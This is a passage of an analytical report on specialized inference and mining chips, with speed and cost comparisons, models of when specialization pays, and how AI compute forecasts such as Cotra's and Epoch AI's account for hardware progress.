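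Taalas measured over 17,000 tokens a second for one user in its own laboratory. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes an outsider's session with the public demo, which showed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. Those speeds come from the demo itself, so the timing is not fully independent, though the demo did write the outline of a 14-chapter book in 0.064 seconds.

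CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that its HC1 chip is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 GPU at a tenth of the power. Taalas measured the GPU itself, and its ratio implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200. The HC1's lead over other specialized chips is smaller. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens a second on the same model and Groq at about 600, which makes the HC1 roughly 8 and 28 times as fast. The blog's author, who had worked for Taalas as a contractor, warned that the chip's 3- to 6-bit weights clearly hurt the quality of the model's answers.

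Precision also changes the comparison with GPUs. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 gigabytes, and Rubin's memory would allow at most 5,500 tokens a second, a third of the HC1's speed. If performance doubles every 20 months, a threefold lead equals less than three years of progress, compared with about ten years for a 73-fold lead. A real GPU would be slower than its memory allows, so the HC1's lead over it would be more than threefold.

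Small models run faster than large ones, so the table also lists each speed multiplied by the model's size. The speeds are what one user sees and do not measure how many users the hardware could serve at once.

| System | Model | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Who measured | Trillion weights used per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, early 2024 | Llama 2 70B | – | 241 | Artificial Analysis | 17 |
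| Cerebras, August 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1,800 | Cerebras; Willison got 1,833 | 14 |
| Cerebras, August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 450 | Cerebras | 32 |
| Taalas HC1, February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3–6 | 17,000 | Taalas; CNX Software saw 15,000–20,000 | 136 |
| Groq 3 LPX, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | – | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis | 106 |

The 2024 Groq result comes from Groq (2024), which quotes Artificial Analysis saying that Groq was more than twice as fast as other providers. By the measure in the last column, Groq's technology improved about sixfold in two and a half years, or roughly one doubling a year. Taalas is only 1.3 times ahead of the LPX system on this measure, but it uses one chip per model copy, while the LPX rack holds 256 chips.

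The HC1 could also be very cheap to run. Its server draws 2.5 kilowatts. Even if the whole server produced only 17,000 tokens a second, a million tokens would take about a minute and use 0.04 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than half a cent at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chip is the bigger cost, and its cost per token depends on how long people want to use the model it runs.

### When the model goes out of date

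When Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026, the chip's only model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already 19 months old. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the model came out in July 2024.

Taalas says it changes only two of a chip's more than 100 layers for a new model and needs about two months to get a design ready for the factory. Making the chips then takes more time. In February, the company planned to put a second, mid-sized model on the same silicon by the middle of the year, and then to build the HC2, for models with around 20 billion weights.

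Whether this is fast enough depends on how long customers stay with a model. Suppose a GPU works for five years, running whatever model is current, and a Taalas chip works until its one model falls out of use. Ignoring electricity, the Taalas chip breaks even when

its cost advantage per token = life of the GPU ÷ life of the model.

The chip has to be five times cheaper per token than the GPU if people use the model for a year after the chip arrives, and ten times cheaper if they switch to another model after six months. A company that has tuned a small model for one routine job might keep it for years and need hardly any cost advantage. Providers of general chatbots would have much more trouble because their customers expect the newest model.

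Etched is much less exposed, because its existing chips can run new transformers. Groq and Cerebras are the least exposed, since they load weights into ordinary memory and can switch models in software. Models could outgrow that memory, though, and Groq needs two more LPUs for each extra gigabyte of weights.

### Deals and deployments in late 2026

Nvidia agreed on 24 December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hire much of its staff. A person involved in the deal, quoted in *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq* (Ma, Kruppa and colleagues), put the price at about $20 billion. That was $13.1 billion above investors' valuation of the company three months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which also notes that such deals avoid the antitrust review a takeover would bring. In October 2026, former Groq engineers sued the board, alleging that it kept billions from other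 shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, followed by announcing in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Within a year, the two big GPU makers had bought into the most extreme alternatives to GPUs, and both intend to sell them alongside their GPUs.

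Deployments are at an early stage. Nvidia said in August that the LPX rack was in full production and named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it. Groq, which still runs its own cloud service, is installing LPX racks with the computer maker Dell. Cerebras signed a deal with Amazon's cloud division in March.

The British startup Fractile, which has no product yet, wants to do the computing inside the SRAM and so avoid separate memory chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was in early talks to buy its chips, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy DRAM-less AI inference chips* did not expect to be ready until around 2027. Fractile had not yet produced even test chips, according to Digital Citizen's *Anthropic may explore custom AI inference chips with UK startup Fractile*. By August the two companies had a preliminary contract worth about $250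 million, with deliveries starting in 2027. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic与Fractile达成初步供应合同，后者寻求65亿美元估值* (2026) repeats a claim of 25 times the speed at a tenth of the cost, which cannot be checked until a chip exists. Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, notes that $6.5 billion would be six times the company's May valuation.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes other Anthropic contracts, for TPUs and GPUs, worth $800 billion, more than 3,000 times as much as the contract above. Anthropic is also designing its own inference chip, reportedly to be made by Samsung, according to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026).

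According to Downing's account of the filing, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers. A chip that made serving customers free would therefore cut the total bill by less than a third. The maximum saving is somewhat higher because research also uses inference.

No public estimate seems to give these chips' share of the world's installed AI computing power. The share is probably very small, because Etched and Fractile had apparently delivered nothing and the LPX rack had only just entered full production. Measuring it in FLOP would make it look even smaller. An LPX rack performs 315 quadrillion operations a second, less than a tenth of the 3,600 quadrillion for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, though the GPU figure is for lower-precision numbers.

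### Faster tokens, but not cheaper ones

For people who need one answer quickly, specialized chips have advanced the speed record in jumps of several years. A 2026 GPU still can't match the speed Cerebras reached in 2024 on the 70-billion-weight model at the same precision, and the LPX result is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The gain in finished work will be smaller, because faster chips don't shorten the time spent waiting for other programs. An AI agent that spends 80% of its time writing tokens and the rest waiting would finish 2.5 times as fast if the tokens came four times as fast.

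Prices for the fastest service have risen instead. According to Briefly, providers using GPUs and LPUs together could charge about $45 per million tokens at a time when OpenAI charged about $15 for its best model. Nvidia advertises ten times the revenue per watt when customers add LPX to Rubin, but that projection assumes buyers pay more for faster tokens, so it is not a tenfold gain in output per watt. GPUs alone still produce the most tokens per watt, so they still set the price of ordinary text generation. The HC1's electricity cost suggests that a chip with a fixed model could undercut them, but so far Taalas has shown this only with a demonstration chip running a small, simplified model.

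## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The previous seven sections contain eight comparisons between a specialized chip and the hardware people used before it. The doubling time used to convert each jump into years is in brackets.

| Case | Baseline | Jump | Years of trend | Public warning before use | Did a published forecast fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES key search, 1998 | PCs with a 200 MHz Pentium | 900–1,400 times per dollar | 15–16 (18 months) | 22 years from the first estimates, 5 from a detailed design | Yes: officials' estimates based on ordinary computers |
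| Bitcoin mining, 2013 | Radeon 7970 GPU | 40 times per joule | 16 (3 years) | 7 months | None found |
| Google's TPU, 2015 | Nvidia K80 GPU | 25–29 times per watt | 11 (2.3 years) | None | None found |
| YouTube encoding, 2018 | Two Skylake CPUs | 7–33 times per dollar | 11–20 (4 years) | None | None found |
| Genome analysis, 2023 | CPUs running GATK | 66 times in speed, 5 in cost | 9 in speed, 3.5 in cost (18 months) | No single launch | Yes, but mostly for other reasons |
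| Chess, 1997 | Cray supercomputers, extrapolated | 44 times in speed | 11 (2 years) | 7 years | Yes: Kasparov's in 1988 |
| Protein simulation, 2007 | AMD Opteron cluster | 122 times in speed | 21 (3 years) | Not known | None found |
| Language models, 2026 | Nvidia Rubin GPU | 7 times in memory speed | 5 (20 months) | 8 months | None found |

The ranking depends on the doubling times assumed. With one doubling every two years in every case, the jump in protein simulation falls from 21 years of progress to 14, and YouTube's gain in H.264 falls from 11 to 6. Mining, the TPU and chess are each equivalent to about 10 years.

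Specialized chips proved a published forecast wrong in only two of the eight cases, DES and chess. The genome forecast failed mainly because people sequenced much less DNA than expected. In the other five cases, the figures for years of trend are hypothetical.

How much warning outsiders got depended on why the builders wanted the chip. Google built its chips for its own data centres and announced them only after it was using them. Butterfly Labs needed orders to pay for its design, so it advertised early. Researchers gave the longest warnings because they published their designs and plans.

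### Separating the design from the transistors

Part of any jump comes from a design that suits the task, and part from the transistors the designers could get. Fuchs and Wentzlaff separated the two with a model fitted to the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. It needs only a chip's process node, area, clock frequency and power limit, and it works as follows:

1. It estimates how many transistors the chip has from its area in square millimetres, A, and its node in nanometres, n:

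   transistors = 4.99 billion × (A / n²)^0.877.

2. It estimates how many of them the power limit allows to run at once. For the newest chips, the number of active transistors in billions, multiplied by the clock frequency in gigahertz, is about 2.15 × W^0.402, where W is the limit in watts.
3. It multiplies the active transistors by the speed or energy efficiency of a transistor at that node, which gives the performance to expect from the chip's physical properties alone.

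For an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres, A / n² is 32, so the chip has about 104 billion transistors. At 1 gigahertz and 800 watts, only about 32 billion of them can run, which explains the loss of throughput described earlier.

The chip specialization return is the total gain divided by the gain this model predicts from transistors. It is meaningful only as a comparison between two chips. In a summary for SIGARCH, the computer architects' professional group, the two researchers point out that a chip with twice the FLOPs of its rival may have four times the transistors. If so, its return is half as high.

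Bitcoin mining is the paper's leading example. The paper compares chips by hashes per second per square millimetre, because mining machines contain different numbers of chips. This figure rose 510-fold between the first 130-nanometre chip at the end of 2012 and the 16-nanometre chips of mid-2016. Better transistors account for a 307-fold rise, so the return, meaning the gain beyond what transistors explain, was 510 / 307, or about 1.7. The paper also gives rounder figures: a total gain of almost 600-fold, with 300-fold from transistors and a return of about 2. By either set of figures, transistors account for about nine-tenths of the doublings.

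The same paper puts the total gain over an old AMD processor at about 600,000-fold, so the first mining chips must have been about 1,000 times as good per square millimetre. The switch to a new kind of chip gave a much larger return than all the design work on mining chips over the next three and a half years.

But a 307-fold gain from transistors in three and a half years is a doubling every five months, far faster than in the rest of the industry. Mining companies were still catching up with newer processes, going from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months.

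### Video decoders, graphics and neural networks

The pattern was similar for chips that decode video. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared 12 designs published between 2006 and 2017, made on processes from 180 to 28 nanometres. The fastest decoded 64 times as many pixels a second as the slowest, and the most efficient decoded 34 times as many per joule. But the fastest had about 36 times as many transistors, and its return was below 1, so its designers used the available transistors less effectively than the designers of the 2006 chip had.

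The graphics comparison used results from 24 video games. Between the 65- and 16-nanometre generations of GPU, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, while the return rose 1.0- to 1.6-fold. The first GPU design on a new process usually had a lower return than the last one on the old process, and later designs made up the difference.

Neural networks on FPGAs were an exception. Engineers made the image-recognition network AlexNet run 24 times as fast within about four years, and a larger network, VGG-16, about 9 times as fast. The return rose by as much as sixfold, partly because engineers were still finding better algorithms, such as one that needs fewer multiplications. But the fastest designs were fastest because they used more of the FPGA's circuits.

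Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that the boost from a new kind of chip comes only once, and the SIGARCH summary explains why. Hashing leaves designers little to change, because the function is fixed and every miner tries inputs by brute force. The one notable trick they mention, ASICBoost, gave a one-time saving of 20%. Engineers had studied video decoding for three decades and converged on similar circuits. Graphics gained mainly from adding more parallel units, which takes more transistors. These same properties make a task worth building a special chip for.

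*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a 2018 working paper by Thompson and Spanuth, contains evidence that seems to point the other way. Among the 500 fastest supercomputers, machines with specialized processors, mostly GPUs, were improving in calculations per watt almost five times as fast as machines with CPUs alone. Both kinds of machine could use new transistors, so a single boost followed by equal progress doesn't fit these results well. One possible explanation is that programmers were still moving work onto the GPUs, which would spread the boost over several years. In genome software, mapping and variant calling also moved to GPUs step by step.

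### Checking a forecast of the limit

In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff also forecast where each kind of chip would stop improving. They assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process and extrapolated past gains to the best chip their model allowed at that size. For mining chips, a straight line gave a limit of 82.1 gigahashes (billion hashes) per joule, while a logarithmic curve, which flattens out, gave 24.4. They thought the logarithmic curve generally fitted energy efficiency better.

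Dividing 1,000 by these figures converts them to joules per terahash, which gives limits of 12.2 and 41 J/TH. Hashrate Index's *Bitmain Antminer S23 XP Hyd 600* lists a 2026 machine that does 600 trillion hashes a second on 5,340 watts. That is 8.9 J/TH, or 112 gigahashes per joule, 37% above the higher limit and 4.6 times the lower one. (Rounding to 9 J/TH gives 111.)

Other machines have also passed the higher limit. Bitdeer (2026) gives 9.45 J/TH for its best model, or 106 gigahashes per joule, which stays above 100 even at the edge of its stated 5% tolerance. Its air-cooled model, at 10.9 J/TH, passes the limit too. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) reports that an earlier S23 computes 580 trillion hashes a second on 5,510 watts. These are all manufacturers' specifications, but buyers can easily measure power draw.

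The lower limit lasted only months. MiningBoard lists a 7-nanometre Bitmain machine from April 2019 at 40 J/TH, or 25 gigahashes per joule.

The forecast missed partly because 5 nanometres was not the last process. *TSMC Goes Big, Samsung Small at 3 nm* (James) reports that Samsung's first chip with its new 3-nanometre transistors went into a Bitcoin miner in 2023. But newer processes do not explain the whole miss. *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining Isn’t Power. It’s Silicon* (Smid) says that Bitmain's S21 series uses a 5-nanometre process and that miners at that node reached the mid-teens in J/TH. At 15 J/TH, a machine does 67 gigahashes per joule, which is within the forecast range. MiningBoard, however, lists a water-cooled S21 at 11 J/TH, or 91 gigahashes per joule, which is above the supposed 5-nanometre limit.

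Low voltage probably explains much of the rest. The forecast took its supply voltages from general scaling equations and an industry roadmap, but mining companies run their chips at unusually low voltages. Halving the voltage cuts switching energy to a quarter. Intel's 7-nanometre mining chip ran at 0.355 volts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner*. Its clock frequency was 1.35 to 1.6 gigahertz, about the 1.4 that Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed, so the low voltage did not force it to run slower than they had modelled.

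The voltage setting also makes published figures for a chip hard to compare. Bitdeer (2025) announced that its SEAL03 chip had reached 9.7 J/TH in a low-voltage, "ultra power-saving" test. MiningBoard lists the A3 series, the machines that followed, at 13 to 14 J/TH.

Design work may have helped too. According to Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines*, Bitdeer's engineers set out to find a circuit for the next series that would not need the newest manufacturing process. That series reached the 9.45 J/TH mentioned above.

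Mining is about as stable as tasks get, yet Fuchs and Wentzlaff's preferred curve was too low by a factor of more than four, even though they had argued that mature, stable tasks are easier to forecast than new ones. The finding that gains mostly follow improvements in transistors has held up better. Smid describes efficiency improving with each new process, from over 30 J/TH at 7 nanometres to the mid-teens at 5 nanometres.

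Wentzlaff has since revised his view of what will limit accelerators. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelled eight process generations beyond 3 nanometres and concluded that chip area will be a greater constraint than power. For performance to keep growing at its past rate, a chip in the last of these generations would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. They suggest making accelerators slightly more general, so that one set of circuits can serve several tasks.

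### When a special chip repays its design cost

The size of a jump does not decide whether anyone will build the chip. Thompson and Spanuth worked out how many chips a maker must sell before a special design beats CPUs. In their model, a CPU costs $100 and lasts four years. A special chip costs $50 to make plus its share of a $30 million design cost. For N chips, the price of one would buy CPUs for

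T = 2 × (1 + 30 million / (50 × N)) years.

The special chip stays at the same speed for all that time, while each new CPU is faster than the last. The buyer does equally well with either when the special chip's initial speedup, S, is

S = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), with r = ln(1 + annual CPU improvement).

They solved this for the CPU progress of the early 2000s and for the slower progress after 2008.

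| Speedup over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When CPU progress slowed, a product with a market of about 83,000 chips no longer needed a 100-fold speedup. A twofold one was enough.

The model has an odd feature, however. With 15,000 chips, each one carries $2,000 of the design cost and sells for as much as 20 CPUs, so T is 82 years. Nobody uses a chip for 82 years. Suppose instead that buyers replace everything every four years and can split the work across as many CPUs as they like. The special chip then pays off when

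50 + 30 million / N < 100 × S,

which takes about 3,000 chips at a 100-fold speedup, 32,000 at tenfold and 200,000 at twofold. The rate of CPU progress no longer appears in the formula. The claim that slower CPUs opened the door to specialized chips therefore depends on buyers keeping a special chip for much longer than a CPU. That is plausible for a video encoder, since YouTube still needs the older formats, and much less so for a chip that holds one language model.

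The number of chips needed to justify a specialized design is proportional to the design cost, which explains how small groups could build some of the chips in the table. EFF spent $80,000 on labour for its DES machine. At that design cost and a tenfold speedup, the original model requires only about 450 chips even if CPUs improve quickly, and EFF's machine used about 1,500. Most companies would pay far more for a design. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* notes that specialized processors are also hard to program, and the working paper estimates the cost at $11 per line of code. Rewriting a 100,000-line program would add about $1 million to the design cost, and rewriting Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. With the cost of rewriting Office included, even a chip with a 100-fold speedup would need sales of around 265,000 units instead of 15,000. Users who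 have paid for the rewriting are also less likely to go back to CPUs.

### Which tasks get a jump

DES and Bitcoin hashing meet all the conditions for specialization described earlier, while Google's TPU lost most of its lead on networks that needed frequent memory accesses. Running databases is a common task, but it fits the conditions badly. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that people had wanted a database chip for decades, but that database calculations are poorly suited to one.

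Demand matters as much. Scientists who need a rare calculation cannot buy enough chips to cover the design cost, and a calculation that changes quickly may no longer be used by the time the chip is ready. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips but would have trouble organizing a joint order. Cloud companies can solve this by paying for the design and renting the chips out, as Google now does with TPUs. Cryptocurrency mining did not have this problem, because the network paid anyone who hashed faster.

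Thompson and Spanuth use electric motors to illustrate the effect of slow progress. Around 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, so the Hamilton-Beach company sold an $11.50 motor that customers could attach to several appliances. Powerful motors stayed expensive, and manufacturers eventually gave each appliance its own motor. CPUs did not undergo a similar shift to specialization for decades because they improved so quickly.

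### How weak baselines inflate speedups

In six of the comparisons from earlier sections, a stronger baseline gives a smaller speedup.

| Chip and original baseline | Speedup | Stronger baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES chip against a Pentium | 60 | The fastest processor tested, an Alpha | 11 |
| TPU against a CPU using floating point | 14.5 | The same CPU using 8-bit numbers | about 4 |
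| YouTube's chip against CPUs, H.264, per dollar | 7 | GPUs | 4.7 |
| Darwin against BWA-MEM | 9,916 | minimap2 | about 330 |
| Eight A100 GPUs against GATK | 66 | Sentieon's CPU software | about 8 |
| Taalas HC1 against an H200 GPU | 73 | The memory limit of a Rubin GPU with 4-bit weights | at least 3 |

The stronger baselines reduce the speedups by factors of 1.5 to 30. At one doubling every two years, that removes 1 to 10 years from the apparent jump, a reduction as large as some of the jumps themselves. In three of the six cases, the stronger baseline is just better software on a CPU. To estimate what a chip adds, a forecaster should therefore first ask what a good programmer could do with the existing hardware.

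The speedup depends on the program even when the chips stay the same. Thompson and Spanuth reprint a list of GPU speedups over CPUs that Nvidia compiled, ranging from 5 to more than 35 times. Three of the programs simulate molecules, and their speedups are 6, 14 and 34 times. Because these three do similar work, the nearly sixfold range suggests that much of each speedup reflects how well programmers had adapted the program to each kind of chip. Nvidia sells the GPUs and chose which programs to list.

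CPUs have become a poor baseline for AI because few companies would run a large model on them. GPUs are harder to beat. In the cases at the start of this section, the specialized chip's advantage over a GPU fell from 40 times in 2013 to between 25 and 29 times in 2015 and 7 times in 2026. The tasks and measures differ, so these three figures don't establish a trend, but GPUs did become much more specialized over those years.

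## How AI forecasts count hardware progress

Forecasters use hardware trends to work out when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train or run an AI of a given ability. Most of them multiply three quantities:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Spending is what a developer pays for computing. Computation per dollar is the number of FLOP (arithmetic operations) that a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much more a developer can do with each FLOP as researchers find better methods. A specialized chip raises computation per dollar, and a tenfold gain there changes a forecast as much as a tenfold rise in spending.

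Hardware progress accounts for the smaller part of recent growth in training computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters. If operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, the rate Epoch measured, they grow by 39% a year, which is a little under a quarter of the total growth when counted in doublings. Spending at the leading companies is growing much faster than 39% a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

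### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain does as a person grows up, to estimate how much computation the final training run would need. Then she calculated when somebody could afford it.

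*Transformative AI and Compute*, a later series of essays, summarizes her assumptions. All three quantities follow S-shaped curves, growing at a steady rate at first and then levelling off:

- Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and stops improving after a millionfold gain, by 2100.
- Spending on one training run starts at about $1 million, the estimated cost of the most expensive published run at the time. It can eventually reach 1% of the GDP of the largest country for up to five years.
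- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10 and 100,000 times.

Cotra also sketched how computation per dollar might rise 144-fold in about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3. Chip designs better suited to deep learning, with lower-precision numbers and faster links between chips, would contribute a factor of 6. Cheaper chips would contribute a factor of 8, as manufacturers spread their research costs over longer product lives and larger volumes. The total is somewhat lower than the 256-fold rise that a steady doubling every 2.5 years would give over 20 years.

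Cotra allowed for specialization as a gradual gain, a factor of 6 spread over two decades. That is 2.6 doublings, or about six and a half years of progress at her rate. It is much less than the 25- to 29-fold advantage in performance per watt that Google's first TPU had over the K80, but the GPUs of 2020 already had circuits for neural networks, so there was less left to gain. Cotra thought the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she no longer required such an AI to be able to do as much.

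According to the essays, AI had no equivalent of the Bitcoin mining chip because there was no single AI calculation to build into a circuit, but chips built for one type of model could be orders of magnitude better if developers settled on it. Etched and Taalas have since bet on building such chips.

### AI 2027 and its successors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Better chips accounted for a factor of about 1.35 and larger production for a factor of about 1.65. The gain from better chips amounts to one doubling every 2.3 years, which is an ordinary trend.

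Dean did expect the leading company to run its AI models on chips specialized for inference by 2027, which would let it run many copies at far more than human speed. Eight months after his forecast, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology.

The AI Futures Project has also projected how much electricity a hypothetical leading company will need up to 2028, based on the reported and expected efficiency of Nvidia's main chips. If the company switched to a design that needs much less power per operation, it would use less electricity than projected or could do more computing with the same supply.

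Epoch AI took a similar approach to forecasting training in a report on AI in 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind. It extended existing trends in computation, power and data, looked for bottlenecks that might stop them, and concluded that developers could probably overcome each one. A forecast like this accounts for a new kind of chip only to the extent that earlier new chips have already raised the trend.

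### What Epoch measured

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) fitted trends to 47 chips, mostly GPUs, that researchers had used in notable AI experiments from 2010 to 2023. The first four rows of the table come from that report, and the last two come from newer work that uses different measures.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 32-bit numbers | 2010–2023 | 2.3 years |
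| Operations per dollar, 32-bit numbers | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Operations per watt, 32-bit numbers | 2010–2023 | 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2010–2023 | 4 years |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold, adjusted for the width of the numbers | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months |

The 32-bit trends leave out much of the gain from specialization. Newer chips have tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices and can use numbers with fewer than 32 bits. Epoch compared each chip's speed on tensor cores with its own speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On average, 16-bit operations were about 8 times as fast, 8-bit ones 13 times and 4-bit ones 18 times. (The summary of Epoch's report rounds the 16-bit gain to tenfold.) At a rate of one doubling every 2.3 years, these gains equal 7 to 10 years of progress.

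Nvidia's H100 gives an idea of how much of this comes from narrower numbers. Its tensor cores are about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, as its ordinary circuits are with 32-bit numbers. Halving the width from 16 bits to 8 therefore doubles the speed. If the same holds from 32 bits to 16, narrower numbers would account for a factor of 4, and the tensor cores for the remaining factor of 7 or 8.

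The choice of measure can change which chip looks best. Epoch found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, did the most 32-bit operations per dollar. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card.

### The trends since 2023

Epoch AI now measures price-performance using a chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. TPP fully counts the operations of tensor cores but leaves out the gain from narrower numbers, since a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide has the same TPP.

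By this measure, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The margin of error puts the doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years, a range that includes the older figure of 2.1 years. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone who extrapolated the trend in mid-2024 would have greatly underestimated progress in 2025, even though no radically new chip had appeared.

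Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per inflation-adjusted dollar as its P100 from 2016, so performance per dollar also doubled every 1.7 years over this longer period. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time would have given a 12-fold gain over those nine years.

Specialized chips from Google and Amazon look even better in these figures. Google's sixth-generation TPU offers 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. At the current pace, that equals a little over two years of progress. But Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin, so an outside customer would gain less by switching. The figures leave out AI chips from Groq, Cerebras and Meta.

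Total computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar because companies keep buying more chips. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin GPU by July. If performance per dollar is still growing 49% a year, spending on chips must be growing about 70% a year.

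### A ceiling for GPUs

Forecasters also have to decide when hardware progress will end. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates this for GPUs from data on 1,948 models released between 2006 and 2021. Its authors found that two features explain almost all of the progress in speed, the size of the transistors and the number of cores. They then projected both features forward until each reached a limit:

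1. Transistors stop shrinking at or before about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a single silicon atom. The median date for this is 2030.
2. Designers can still fit in more cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until the cores become too simple to work well. The median date for this is 2033.

In 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates, GPUs stopped improving between 2027 and 2035, at speeds of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second.

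The model leaves out tensor cores, chips built in three dimensions, and any other kind of hardware, so its ceiling is of little use for forecasting AI. In 2023 the H100's tensor cores already did 495 trillion operations a second in a format Nvidia offers as a substitute for 32-bit numbers. That is within the range where the model predicts progress will end. Rubin does 50 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, 50 times the upper end of that range. GPUs could reach the ceiling on schedule while AI chips continued to improve. Cotra's millionfold limit is broader, because it also includes specialization and cheaper manufacturing.

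The article's estimate is that GPUs at the limit would deliver 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming they last three years. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so a GPU that does 100 trillion operations a second performs about 10²² operations in that time. Operations per dollar are that total divided by the GPU's price, so for a $1,000 GPU the limit would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, a thousand times lower than the article's figure.

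### What peak speed leaves out

Nearly all of these figures count peak operations per second, the speed a chip would reach with all its arithmetic circuits busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses peak 8-bit speed to convert every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, and puts the world total at more than 15 million. As chip designs diverge, peak speed becomes a worse guide to how much AI the world can run, for three reasons.

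Well-tuned training runs typically use 35–50% of their chips' peak performance, and poorly tuned ones as little as 10–20%. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Better software can therefore add computing power that isn't included in a count of chips, but a company that already uses 40% of the peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5.

Operations on different chips are also not equivalent. They can use numbers of different widths, which TPP corrects for, but other differences are harder to correct for. FuriosaAI, for example, builds its chip around tensor contraction, a more general operation than the matrix multiplication that GPUs use, so the peak speeds of the two kinds of chip measure somewhat different work.

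The third problem is memory. Trackers usually count the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside a GPU. Groq's chips have no HBM, so they add nothing to this total, however fast their on-chip memory is.

Trend lines can also fail for ordinary GPUs when designers change their priorities. Epoch's 2023 report estimated that memory bandwidth doubles every four years. The H100, which went on sale in 2022, reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory, so that trend implies about 6.6 trillion in 2026. Rubin reads 22 trillion, more than three times as much.

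AI agents make this worse because their work is so varied. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the amount of arithmetic an agent needs for each byte of memory it reads differs greatly between, for example, a chatbot and a program that operates a computer. It describes a common belief that inference for agents will need more specialized hardware. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, an early example, handles prefill while other GPUs decode. Splitting the work this way increases output without raising any chip's peak speed.

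### A separate model for each design

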